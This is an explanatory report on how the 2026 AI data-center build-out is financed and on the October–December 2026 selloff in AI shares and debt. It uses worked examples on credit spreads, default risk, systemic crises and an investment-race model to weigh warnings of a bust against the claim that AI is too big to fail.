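# Warnings of an AI investment bust and the claim that AI is too big to fail, October 2026

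## How is the AI build-out paid for, and when is a loss systemic?

The AI investment boom is the rush since about 2023 to build data centers that train and run artificial intelligence. Most of the building is in the United States, and a handful of very large technology companies pay for most of it. When those companies set out their 2026 budgets in February, a Bloomberg article on Advisor Perspectives (2026) compared their spending to the telecommunications bubble of the 1990s and, more tentatively, to the nineteenth-century railroads. In October 2026, as AI shares fell, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) named an AI-driven market correction as one of three main risks to financial stability. In the same week, the market strategist Ed Yardeni argued that AI is too big to fail. Judging between these views requires knowing whose money built the data centers and who loses it if the data centers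 earn less than planned.

### What the money buys

A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the cooling and power equipment to keep them running. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that the building accounts for about a quarter of the cost and the equipment inside for the rest. Most of the spending therefore goes into chips and servers, which age much faster than the building.

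Accountants class all of this as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money a company spends on long-lived assets. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, which rent out computing power over the internet and also use it themselves. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capex by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. It also implies that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, though Fortune (2026) puts that year's total at just over $200 billion. Tom's Hardware (2026) gives their 2025 total as about $410 billion. The companies' own forecasts for 2026 now add up to $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January.

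SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, adds as much as $88 billion. That could bring the 2026 total to $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which compares it with the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defense in a year.

Capex covers only what a company has already bought. The hyperscalers have also signed contracts for later years, and these have grown even faster. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg count from the end of October, puts these commitments at more than $3 trillion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, made up of $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year before. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data-center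 leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years.

Most of these promises are not yet debts in the accounting sense. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares them to a family's agreement to rent a vacation house for the next five summers. The family owes that money, but a bank would not count it like a mortgage. Published totals vary considerably because analysts count different things. The Bloomberg count includes some items unrelated to data centers, such as content licenses, and excludes existing debt and leases already running. The Bank of England's figure is higher, at slightly more than $4 trillion, because it adds debt already issued, guarantees and backup facilities to the leases and purchases, as EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains. Companies may not spend all the money they have promised.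 Axios points out that they could in theory renegotiate, and that nobody outside the companies knows the timetable.

### Who pays, and who gets hurt

Four groups pay for the build-out. Hyperscalers have large, profitable businesses in advertising, software or retail as well as cloud computing. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips and then rent out access to them. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the models and rent much of the computing they need, using money from customers and from investors, including hyperscalers. Lenders finance all three groups. They include banks, which take deposits, and nonbanks, which lend or invest without taking deposits. The nonbanks are insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and private credit funds, whose loans bypass both banks and the public bond market.

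Now take an invented data center that cost $10 billion. Demand disappoints, and it turns out to be worth $6 billion.

If Microsoft owns it outright, the $4 billion loss is about 3 percent of a year's profit, based on the nearly $134 billion that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports for its latest fiscal year. Shareholders complain, but Microsoft still pays every creditor on time.

If a neocloud owns the asset and borrowed $8 billion to build it, the company owes more than the asset is worth, and its owners have lost their $2 billion. The company may keep paying interest for a while if its tenants keep paying, but it has no advertising business to support it and will struggle to refinance the loan when it falls due.

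An AI lab in the same position probably owns no buildings but has committed to years of rent. If investors stop funding the lab, it stops paying, and the landlord takes the loss. This matters because a few labs have made a large share of these commitments. A post on the IEEE Communications Society's blog, ComSoc's *Ookla*, attributes more than $1 trillion of the big cloud companies' roughly $2 trillion in outstanding orders to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those orders may therefore protect the cloud companies less in a downturn than the total suggests.

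The lender who put up the $8 billion gets back $6 billion at best. What happens next depends on how the lender is funded. Most private credit funds lock in their investors' money for the life of the loans, which Aldasoro and colleagues put at around four to eight years, so the investors take a loss but cannot withdraw early. A bank is more fragile. Suppose it has $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of its own capital, with depositors and other creditors supplying the rest. A $2 billion loss on one loan wipes out 40 percent of that capital. The bank then has to lend less, including to businesses with no connection to AI, and its uninsured depositors can withdraw their money the same day.

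### From cash to debt

For most of the boom, the hyperscalers funded new data centers from operating cash flow, the cash generated by their ordinary business. They had historically carried much less debt than other US companies. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, described how this was ending as planned investment outgrew the available cash. Selling new shares was a poor alternative because AI valuations were volatile and new stock dilutes existing owners. Debt spreads the cost over the years in which a data center earns revenue.

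Some of that borrowing comes from private credit funds, whose lending is hard to see from outside. Their outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, or nearly 8 percent of all private credit loans, and the economists projected $300–600 billion by 2030. They still judged the risks to financial stability moderate. Only about one fund in five lent to such companies, and these loans made up around 5 percent of the average fund's total.

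The figures have moved in one direction since then. A useful one is free cash flow, the operating cash flow left after a company pays for its buildings and machines (capex). The table shows the companies' October capex forecasts, from Fitzgerald, alongside their third-quarter free cash flow, which 王 (2026) compiled for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| Company | Capex forecast for 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
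|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over twelve months (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). In May, analysts forecast that capital expenditure would absorb 94 percent of the five largest spenders' combined operating cash flow in 2026, up from 40 percent in 2023 (International Banker, 2026, *Financing the AI Boom*). That forecast proved too low, as five technology giants had invested $557 billion between January and the end of October, more than their operations had brought in (פדובה, 2026, *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט*, in the Israeli daily Globes). The rating agency S&P expects the big spenders to have negative free cash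 flow through 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

Bonds fill much of the gap. Hyperscalers sold a little over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to a BIS figure cited by International Banker. For 2026, the Bank of England estimates more than $305 billion of AI-related bond issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be around 8 percent of all bond borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. Some further borrowing is done through off-balance-sheet vehicles, separate companies that build a data center and lease it to a hyperscaler, so most of it never appears in the hyperscaler's accounts.

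This doesn't mean that the hyperscalers are in trouble. In May, analysts at the bond manager PIMCO, quoted in International Banker, found that four of the five had hardly any debt beyond their cash holdings, and that technology was still the least indebted sector in the country. Part of Alphabet's shortfall for the quarter came from a $5.2 billion European Union fine and a build-up of its own chips for sale. Companies that spend more than they earn on new buildings can usually stop building, but they are becoming less free to do so. A company with $800 billion of signed contracts has less freedom to stop than its capex forecast suggests.

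### Yield, spread and default

Arguments about AI often involve bond yields and credit spreads. Suppose a company sells a bond for $100 and promises to pay back $106 in a year. The buyer earns 6 percent, which is the bond's yield. If a US government bond of the same maturity yields 4 percent, the company is paying 2 percentage points more than the government. That difference is the credit spread. Traders measure it in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so this spread is 200 basis points.

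Why would anyone want the extra? Because the company might default, that is, fail to pay what it promised. Say that in a default the holder recovers only $40. The 200 points then make up for a default risk of about 3 percent: on average, a 97 percent chance of $106 and a 3 percent chance of $40 are worth the same $104 that the government pays for certain. (Real spreads also include something for the nuisance of holding a bond that is hard to sell, so they overstate the odds of default somewhat.)

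Then investors get nervous and want 8 percent. The bond is still due to pay $106, so its price drops to about $98.15. The spread has doubled to 400 basis points, and the implied chance of default is now around 6 percent. The holder has lost nearly $2 on paper, even though the company hasn't missed a payment. On a ten-year bond with the same 6 percent interest, the loss would be over $13. The company pays nothing extra on the bond it has already sold, but its next $10 billion of borrowing will cost it $200 million more a year. For a neocloud that has to keep borrowing, that extra interest can turn a worry about default into an actual default.

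Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI-related companies a spread of 6.2 percentage points, against 6.1 for other companies. Lenders saw AI as an average risk, while shareholders were paying prices that only outsized profits could justify. The economists concluded that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the profits. The borrowers are companies that the data firm PitchBook classifies under AI, big data and cloud technology, with an average loan of $169 million. Most are not the giants whose shares led the market, so the comparison between lenders and shareholders is a loose one.

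### When a loss becomes systemic

People use the word "crash" for three different events. The first is a fall in share prices, which makes shareholders poorer but may do no wider damage. The October falls in AI shares wiped more than $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100 in one day, but did not by themselves close any bank. The second is a recession, a broad drop in output and jobs. The third is a systemic crisis, a breakdown in finance itself, in which sound businesses cannot borrow and payments or trading may stop working. Systemic risk is the risk that losses in one part of finance cause such a breakdown across the whole economy. The IMF makes a similar distinction. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026) summarizes the IMF's October report as saying that a shock need not threaten stability on its own, but can become systemic if existing weaknesses amplify it until it damages the supply of credit.

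The dot-com crash shows that a loss can be very large without being systemic. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value. Many internet companies failed, as did telephone carriers that had borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable, including WorldCom, whose 2002 bankruptcy was then the largest in American history. The economy went into recession in 2001, and the dot-com boom ended with the sharpest drop in growth of the past investment booms that Aldasoro and colleagues compare. Yet only about twenty US banks failed from 2000 through 2002. Most of the losses fell on people and funds that had bought shares with their own money, so they did not have to sell other assets to repay creditors.

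In 2008 the losses fell on the lenders themselves. American banks and investment firms held large amounts of mortgages and securities built from them, bought with borrowed money, much of it due back within days. Lehman Brothers had roughly $30 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so it would be wiped out if those assets lost little more than 3 percent of their value. As house prices dropped, the firms' creditors refused to renew their loans. The firms sold whatever they could, which pushed prices down further and left other firms owing more than their assets were worth. Lehman failed in September, and within days lending between financial companies had nearly stopped. More than 450 US banks failed over the following four years or so, and unemployment reached 10 percent.

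The January figures suggested that the AI build-out was being paid for by rich companies with modest debts, and that their lenders had only a small share of their money at stake. Borrowing since then has probably made a systemic loss more likely. It is hard to say how much more likely, because the total of AI debt matters less than how much the holders of that debt have themselves borrowed, and nobody publishes that number. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), spillovers from one market to another were still limited in late November.

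The rescues of 2008 also popularized an older phrase, "too big to fail." It describes a firm or sector whose collapse would do so much harm that people expect the government to prevent it. The usual tool is a backstop, a public promise to lend, guarantee debts or buy assets if private money dries up. Size alone is not enough. The government let WorldCom go bankrupt even though it was enormous. Expecting a rescue also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss, because lenders accept a smaller credit spread for the same risk of default. In the example above, a lender wanted 200 basis points to accept a 3 percent risk. If the same lender believes there is an even chance that the government will pay the debt in full, it will accept a 6 percent risk for the same 200 points.

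## What happened to AI shares and debt from October to December 2026?

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, set a record on 6 October 2026. Chip shares began to fall the next day. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the big chipmakers, fell for six straight sessions through 14 October (Phillips and Peck, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, 2026). The slide did not show in the wider market at first, and US shares still ended the week higher on 9 October (Associated Press, *Wall Street finishes its record-setting week with gains*, 2026).

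### The week of 12 to 16 October

The strain was clearest in the debt of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud. By Monday 12 October, insuring its debt against default for five years cost about 881 basis points a year, up from 547 at the end of June, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). Investors sold the company's bonds heavily on Tuesday, the day the IMF warned of an AI correction. They sold the bonds again on Wednesday, and its shares fell 15.5 percent.

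Also on Wednesday, the government reported that inflation had sped up in September. The S&P 500 fell 1.1 percent and the Nasdaq Composite 1.9 percent, their worst day since July, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large companies, fell only 0.1 percent. New York stocks recovered slightly on Thursday, but on Friday the Nasdaq dropped another 2.1 percent, with Micron down 5.6 percent and Intel down 5.8 percent.

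In the week ending October 16, the Nasdaq lost 4.5 percent and the S&P 500 lost 1.9 percent, while the Dow gained 0.7 percent. It was the worst week since June for the Nasdaq and the S&P 500, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026) reported a much larger fall in CoreWeave's shares, which lost more than a quarter of their value in five trading days.

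Associated Press reports carried by ABC cited inflation as the trigger for the sell-off. Faster price rises made it more likely that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates, and more expensive borrowing could slow the building of data centers. Inflation helps explain Wednesday's fall but not the start of the decline, because chip shares had already fallen for five sessions, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default was rising before the inflation figures were published.

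Another reason to worry was that several companies had put off selling shares to the public, including Firmus, an Australian data-center operator backed by Nvidia. The research firm Gartner also estimated that AI data-center operators will need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn healthy returns. It projected only $3.6 trillion, according to Yardeni (2026) in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*. Phillips and Peck found the immediate cause of Wednesday's selling hard to pinpoint, and there was probably no single one. Investors already doubted that data centers would earn enough, and higher interest rates increased the amount they needed to earn.

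### What CoreWeave's bond prices implied

In April CoreWeave had sold $2.75 billion of bonds paying 9.75 percent interest. By Wednesday they were trading at 81 cents on the dollar, which meant a yield of more than 15 percent, and on Thursday the yield passed 16 percent. The lower price doesn't change the interest CoreWeave pays on those bonds, about $268 million a year, but replacing them at 16 percent would raise it to $440 million a year. "You can't refinance it at 15%," David Royal, chief investment officer of the financial firm Thrivent, told MarketWatch.

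The insurance mentioned above is a credit default swap, in which the buyer pays a yearly premium and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. By 15 October the premium on CoreWeave's debt had reached about 1,000 basis points, or $10 a year for every $100 insured. If bondholders recover $40 of each $100 in a default, as in the earlier example, the seller loses $60. A $10 premium therefore compensates for a default risk of roughly one in six each year, or about 60 percent over five years. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) put the implied five-year risk at nearly 63 percent, up from about 30 percent a year earlier.

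Those odds are probably too high. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) described growing demand for this insurance from investors seeking a hedge. A fund that already owns CoreWeave's debt may pay more than the fair price for protection, much as homeowners do for fire insurance.

CoreWeave responded that its backlog of customer orders "more than supports all of our debt obligations," which is a reasonable defense as long as the customers pay. Its need to borrow more is a harder problem. Analysts expected revenue of almost $13 billion in 2026 and a loss of $2.13 billion, but in August CoreWeave had raised its capital spending forecast to $35–39 billion. It can't fund that from sales, so it has to keep finding lenders.

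CoreWeave reported $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), while Reuters put its debt at around $50 billion in October. New borrowing over the summer may explain some of the difference, and a broader definition of debt may explain the rest.

### Strong and weak borrowers

The selloff affected some AI debt more than others. The table gives prices from MarketWatch and from Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026), all in basis points. The company rows show the yearly cost of five-year default insurance, and the bond rows show average spreads over US government bonds (Treasuries).

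| Borrower | Earlier level | Mid-October level |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 547 (end of June) | about 1,000 |
| SoftBank, a Japanese investor in AI companies | 400 (a day earlier) | 424 |
| Oracle | 262 (a day earlier) | 288 |
| US junk bonds rated CCC | 904 (early May) | 1,267 |
| All US junk bonds | not given | 316 |

Junk bonds are bonds issued by companies with weak credit ratings, and CCC is near the bottom of the rating scale. The rating agency S&P put CoreWeave a step higher, in the B category, but the company's bonds were trading more like CCC bonds.

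Default insurance on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also hit record prices that week, though at levels far below Oracle's. These records were less alarming than they sound, because the companies had little debt until recently and even a record price could be low. Later in the month, *Is AI Useless?* (Yardeni, 2026) observed that investors still treated the dominant technology companies' debt almost like a government's, while charging much more to the indebted firms that build and run data centers. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) quoted the JPMorgan strategist David Lebovitz, who described the same change as markets learning to "differentiate between players, business models and financing approaches."

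Oracle is a hyperscaler with a large software business, but its spread of 288 basis points implies a chance of default of about one in five over five years, by the same arithmetic as for CoreWeave. The price of credit seems to have followed how much a company had borrowed relative to its cash, rather than what kind of company it was.

The broader junk-bond market stayed fairly calm. Its average spread of 3.16 percentage points was low by past standards, whereas in December 2008 it exceeded 20 points. Tim Holland, an investment officer at Orion Advisor Solutions, thought junk bonds were still paying investors too little for the risk. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) noted that the average junk yield reached 8.41 percent on 14 October, its highest in 18 months. Most of that yield came from high Treasury yields rather than fear of default.

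### Interest rates before and during the selloff

Borrowing had become more expensive before anyone panicked about AI. In September the Fed raised its benchmark rate for the first time since 2023. Late that month a surprisingly strong economic report renewed fears of inflation and put more pressure on shares, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/23/2026* (2026). Lenders base the rates on long-term loans on the ten-year Treasury yield, so when that yield rises, nearly every company pays more to borrow.

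This yield was probably about 5.1 to 5.2 percent in the middle of October and roughly 5 percent by the 26th. Yardeni's first post put it at 5.10 percent on 15 October, after a fall of 9 basis points that day. That implies 5.19 percent the day before, which is what MarketWatch reported that Wednesday afternoon. The second post, on 26 October, seems to conflict with the first because it placed the yield near the top of a range of 4 to 5 percent. But that range is loose, and the post also called the yield the highest since 2007. The Treasury Department's daily series reached 4.98 percent in October 2023, so a yield higher than any since 2007 must have been around 5 percent or more.

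The direction of the yield was more unusual than its level. Inflation normally pushes yields up, because investors want compensation for it and expect the Fed to respond. On the morning of 14 October, the inflation report pushed the yield briefly above 5.30 percent, but the increase was gone by the end of the day. The yield fell further on the 15th, even though a second inflation report was also higher than expected.

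But two forces were pushing Treasury yields down. The first was demand from people selling risky shares and bonds, many of whom put the money into Treasuries. The second was doubt about growth. AI construction had become a major source of US growth, so a slowdown would mean less borrowing and less need for high interest rates in later years. Yardeni favored the second explanation.

The yields on different maturities give it some support. Ten-year and thirty-year yields fell by 9 and 10 basis points, while the two-year yield, which depends mostly on what the Fed does soon, fell only slightly. A rush for safety would probably have pulled the two-year yield down more, though the inflation reports may have held it up.

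Lower Treasury yields soften the selloff's effect on borrowing costs for a company like Microsoft. If its spread rises by 9 basis points on a day when the Treasury yield falls by 9, its borrowing cost doesn't change. The yield on CoreWeave's April bonds had risen by more than 5 percentage points since they were sold, so a 9-basis-point fall in Treasury yields offset almost none of that increase.

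### From the late-October recovery to the November low

On 22 October the S&P 500 fell 1.2 percent and the Nasdaq 2.6 percent as investors sold AI shares. But most US shares rose that day, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026).

Shares rose strongly on Monday 26 and Tuesday 27 October, and on Wednesday the Fed left interest rates unchanged. Micron gained 5.9 percent that Wednesday, and the Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix rose as much as 9.4 percent after excellent earnings, according to *AI Jitters Continue While Fed Pauses Hiking Rates* (Yardeni, 2026).

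Then, on Thursday, Alphabet's shares fell about 12 percent, their worst day on record. The company had reported another quarter in which it spent more cash than it took in, and it planned to keep spending heavily. Alphabet could easily repay its lenders, but its shareholders own what is left after the spending, which for now was negative.

Large companies could still borrow. In the same week, Ma (2026) reported in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* that Microsoft had sold $25 billion of bonds and SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt financing. Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling new shares, even though this would dilute its existing shareholders, so it may have been reluctant to borrow the whole amount.

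The selling of AI shares spread worldwide on 5 November, two days after US midterm elections in which many voters had shown hostility to data centers. Asian chipmakers fared worst. Technology shares lost 6.7 percent that week, and the FTSE World index lost 2.5 percent (Yardeni 2026, *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL*). Energy shares fell even more, by 10.4 percent, for reasons related to the Middle East. Real estate and consumer companies rose, so investors were still moving money between industries.

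Good news from AI companies did little to stop the decline. On 17 November Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, with $65.3 billion in profit, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026). The figures showed that customers were still buying chips, but not whether those customers would earn the money back, which investors doubted.

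Two days later Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) called it the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 17 percent on their first day. The next day, 20 November, the S&P 500 hit its low for the autumn, 11.6 percent below its October record. Even in the worst week of the selloff, investors were willing to put a record sum into an AI company they liked. The share price was volatile, however. Fortune reported that it fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45 percent above it by 4 December.

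### A rebound, then another fall

Shares soared on Monday 23 November on news that Jensen Huang was back as Nvidia's chief executive. They swung wildly for the rest of the week, but it was still Wall Street's best in more than a year, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Despite that week, the S&P 500 lost 3.1 percent in November and the Nasdaq 3.8 percent, according to Yardeni's *Tug-of-War* (2026). As before, the losses were concentrated in technology. Technology companies in the S&P 500 lost 9.7 percent and the chip index 11.7 percent, while the Dow lost 1.8 percent.

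On Friday 4 December AI shares fell sharply again, erasing the week's gains. Investors' concerns had shifted somewhat since October, from borrowing costs to sales. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20 percent below its target for the quarter. Because so many of the cloud companies' orders come from OpenAI, its weak sales threaten the companies that have built data centers for it. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years, and CoreWeave's also dropped sharply.

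Nvidia fell 7.81 percent, partly for reasons specific to the company. The news site Semafor had reported that Nvidia was likely to miss the deadline for its quarterly report. The day before, senators had questioned Huang about the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. AMD and Broadcom fell around 8 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

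The ten-year Treasury yield also fell that day, from 5.08 to 5.02 percent. Xinhua attributed this to investors seeking safety, but a weak jobs report probably contributed. US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, while forecasters had expected them to add 85,000. Traders still saw a 95 percent chance that the Fed would raise rates on 9 December, so borrowers could expect little relief from high interest rates.

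The table shows how the three main indexes moved during the selloff. The figures come from ABC News, Xinhua and Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

| Index | 9 October | 16 October | 27 November | 4 December | Change since 9 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 51,655 | 52,002 | 50,781 | 50,761 | −1.7% |
| S&P 500 | 7,812 | 7,659 | 7,298 | 7,297 | −6.6% |
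| Nasdaq Composite | 27,366 | 26,140 | 24,130 | 24,187 | −11.6% |

Even the Nasdaq was still up about 4 percent since the start of the year. But its dot-com collapse took two and a half years, so eight weeks is too short for a fair comparison.

### What had broken by early December

No large AI borrower is reported to have defaulted by 4 December, but seven weeks is too short a period to show much about the risk of default. Even if CoreWeave's risk really was one in six a year, its chance of defaulting between mid-October and early December was only about 2 percent.

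The deals that fell through were mostly share offerings, such as the one Firmus pulled back from. There are no reports of a failed bond sale by one of the giants, and Microsoft's went ahead during the turmoil. The absence of failed sales means little for weaker companies, because a borrower facing a yield of 15 percent will usually wait rather than risk a public failure. Ma noted that neoclouds might have to pull back on building as their borrowing costs rose. If they do, the first sign may be a project that never starts, which is harder to spot than a cancellation.

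Banks had no visible trouble either. Bank of America's shares sank on 14 October, but that followed a smaller profit than analysts had expected, and no bank had failed or sought emergency help over AI loans. Losses on private loans can stay hidden for longer, because the lender can give a struggling borrower more time and the loans have no market price to reveal the problem.

The largest companies had not cut their capital spending either. At the end of October, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were going ahead with their plans, and Microsoft said that its spending would accelerate. Ma cites forecasts that those four companies and Oracle will together invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. But the companies' plans all predate the November low, and most of the companies will not update them until they report earnings in late January.

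## Why might AI investment stop suddenly, and what would that do to growth?

*Progress and peril*, the opening chapter of the BIS's annual report on the world economy, explains why the hyperscalers might one day have to cut back all at once. The BIS published it in June 2026, months before the selloff.

### A race that leads companies to overspend

According to the BIS, many AI companies seem to believe that a few firms with the best technology will end up with most of the market. A company that believes this sees building slowly as too risky, because it may earn nothing if it finishes fifth. It therefore builds more than it otherwise would, and its rivals respond by building more too. None of them knows what the market will be worth, and by the time they find out, they will have already spent the money on chips and buildings.

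If AI earns less than investors hoped, they may suddenly stop supplying new money. Companies that spend more cash than they take in would then have to cut investment, and the boom would become what the BIS called a "protracted investment bust." The bust would probably last long because the industry would already own more computing capacity than it could use profitably.

Electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment are scarce, so companies sign long contracts to secure future supplies. Those contracts may delay a halt in investment, but they also increase the losses if demand for AI is lower than expected.

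AI investment can also collapse while demand for AI is still growing quickly. Suppose a company has 100 full data centers. If it expects demand to grow by 50 percent next year, it builds 50 more. If it expects growth of 20 percent instead, it builds only 20, which is 60 percent less construction.

### The race in numbers

Economists call this kind of race a contest. In a simplified example with invented numbers, five equal firms compete for a prize worth $1,000 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each firm spends $160 billion, so together they spend $800 billion. That leaves a surplus of $200 billion, or an expected gain of $40 billion per firm.

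Each of them does best by spending $160 billion as long as the others do the same. If one cut its budget to $80 billion, its chance of winning would drop from 20 to 11 percent and its expected gain would fall to $31 billion. If it instead spent $240 billion, its chance would rise to 27 percent, but the extra spending would reduce its expected gain to $33 billion.

All five would do better if they agreed to spend $80 billion each. Every firm would still have one chance in five, and its expected gain would triple to $120 billion. But any firm that broke the agreement and went back to $160 billion would raise its own expected gain to $173 billion, so the agreement probably wouldn't last. (It might also be illegal.)

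If the firms spend their $800 billion and the prize turns out to be worth only $700 billion, the winner still makes $540 billion, but the other four lose $160 billion each, and the sector loses $100 billion overall. If the firms had known the true value before spending, they would have spent $112 billion each and kept a combined surplus of $140 billion.

The totals are the same whether one firm wins the whole prize or the firms split it in proportion to their spending. The result depends on each firm's spending taking business from its rivals without making the prize any bigger.

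### How the BIS model differs

In the example, spending decides only who wins, so nearly all of it is wasted from society's point of view. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper from July, uses a model in which data centers are also useful, so there is an efficient amount to build. It estimates that competition pushes investment to about 1.5 times that amount. If $2 trillion of data centers would be efficient, the companies would build $3 trillion.

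The estimate rises to about three times the efficient amount if customers wouldn't buy much more computing at lower prices. The paper presents its authors' views, not those of the BIS.

The model also includes debt and circular financing, in which AI companies invest in their own customers. AI hardware has few other uses, so companies that sell it in a bust get low prices, and those with more debt lose more. In the working paper, racing to commit money early makes a bust more likely, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust.

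The June chapter uses the model to calculate the sector's surplus (revenue minus capital spending and debt payments) for total commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. It compares a case where AI brings in all the expected revenue with a bad case where AI's productivity is 50 percent lower and some of the financing unwinds. The surplus shrinks as companies commit more, and in the bad case it can become negative. The bad case is a harsher shock than the 30 percent fall in the simple example. A 50 percent fall in that example would turn the $200 billion surplus into a $300 billion loss.

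The BIS does not estimate how likely the bad case is. In the model, AI companies can each behave sensibly and still overspend as a group, but whether they have done so depends on how much demand there is for AI.

### Is the demand real?

Demand for AI computing was strong at the start of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, January 2026) found that existing AI data centers were running at roughly full capacity. The three largest cloud businesses had taken in about $350 billion over the previous four quarters, and their revenue was growing by well over 20 percent a year.

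The three economists, who work at the Bank of Italy, also calculated how quickly the equipment pays for itself. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips cost about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land and building. It rented for $6.6–10.1 million a year at published prices and cost about $0.2 million a year to run, so a rack in constant use would recover its cost within a year.

CoreWeave, for one, still loses money, so there is reason to worry despite earnings like these. Either its large customers pay much less than the published prices, or it spends the difference on interest and equipment that isn't yet in use. Carpinelli and colleagues themselves warned that companies may have to replace their chips so often that little cash is left for investors.

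Investment in AI may itself be evidence that AI will pay off. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assumed that companies invest only if they expect at least to break even. They calculated that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7 times to justify the investment forecast for 2027. That would add a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to US economic growth by 2030, depending on whether more such jumps follow.

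The contest model weakens this inference. In the five-firm example, every company expects to make money and has good reason to spend $160 billion, yet most of the spending doesn't enlarge the prize. High investment could therefore reflect either a very productive technology or a wasteful race.

Productivity statistics don't settle the question yet. The BIS cites studies in which AI saved workers 20–50 percent of the time they spent on particular tasks, but most estimates of the gain for the whole economy are below 1 percent a year. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), found that productivity had grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but the trends had changed little over time.

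New technologies have often taken years to raise measured productivity, so the lack of a measured gain by mid-2026 is weak evidence about AI's eventual value. But lenders can't wait as long, because a productivity boom in 2035 won't help a company repay bonds that fall due in 2029.

### What happened after earlier booms

The BIS compares AI with American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s. In each case a real technological breakthrough attracted more money than the eventual profits could justify. Investment then fell, and a recession followed.

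These comparisons are useful as warnings, but they don't show how often technology booms end badly, because the BIS picked four that did. The investment figures also differ in scope, since those for canals count only canal building, while those for the 1920s cover all private fixed investment in the United States. Investment in a narrow category can triple without mattering much to the economy, so the figures are a better guide to how fast each boom grew than to how much damage its end could do. The 1920s boom ended in the Great Depression, which also had other causes, including thousands of bank failures.

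In January, Aldasoro and colleagues tried to measure the damage from a bust using six booms since the 1970s: the dot-com boom, three oil booms in the United States and Canada, Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s. In the year after a boom ended, growth was on average more than 1 percentage point lower than during the boom. They found little sign of a lasting benefit to growth, even after the dot-com boom.

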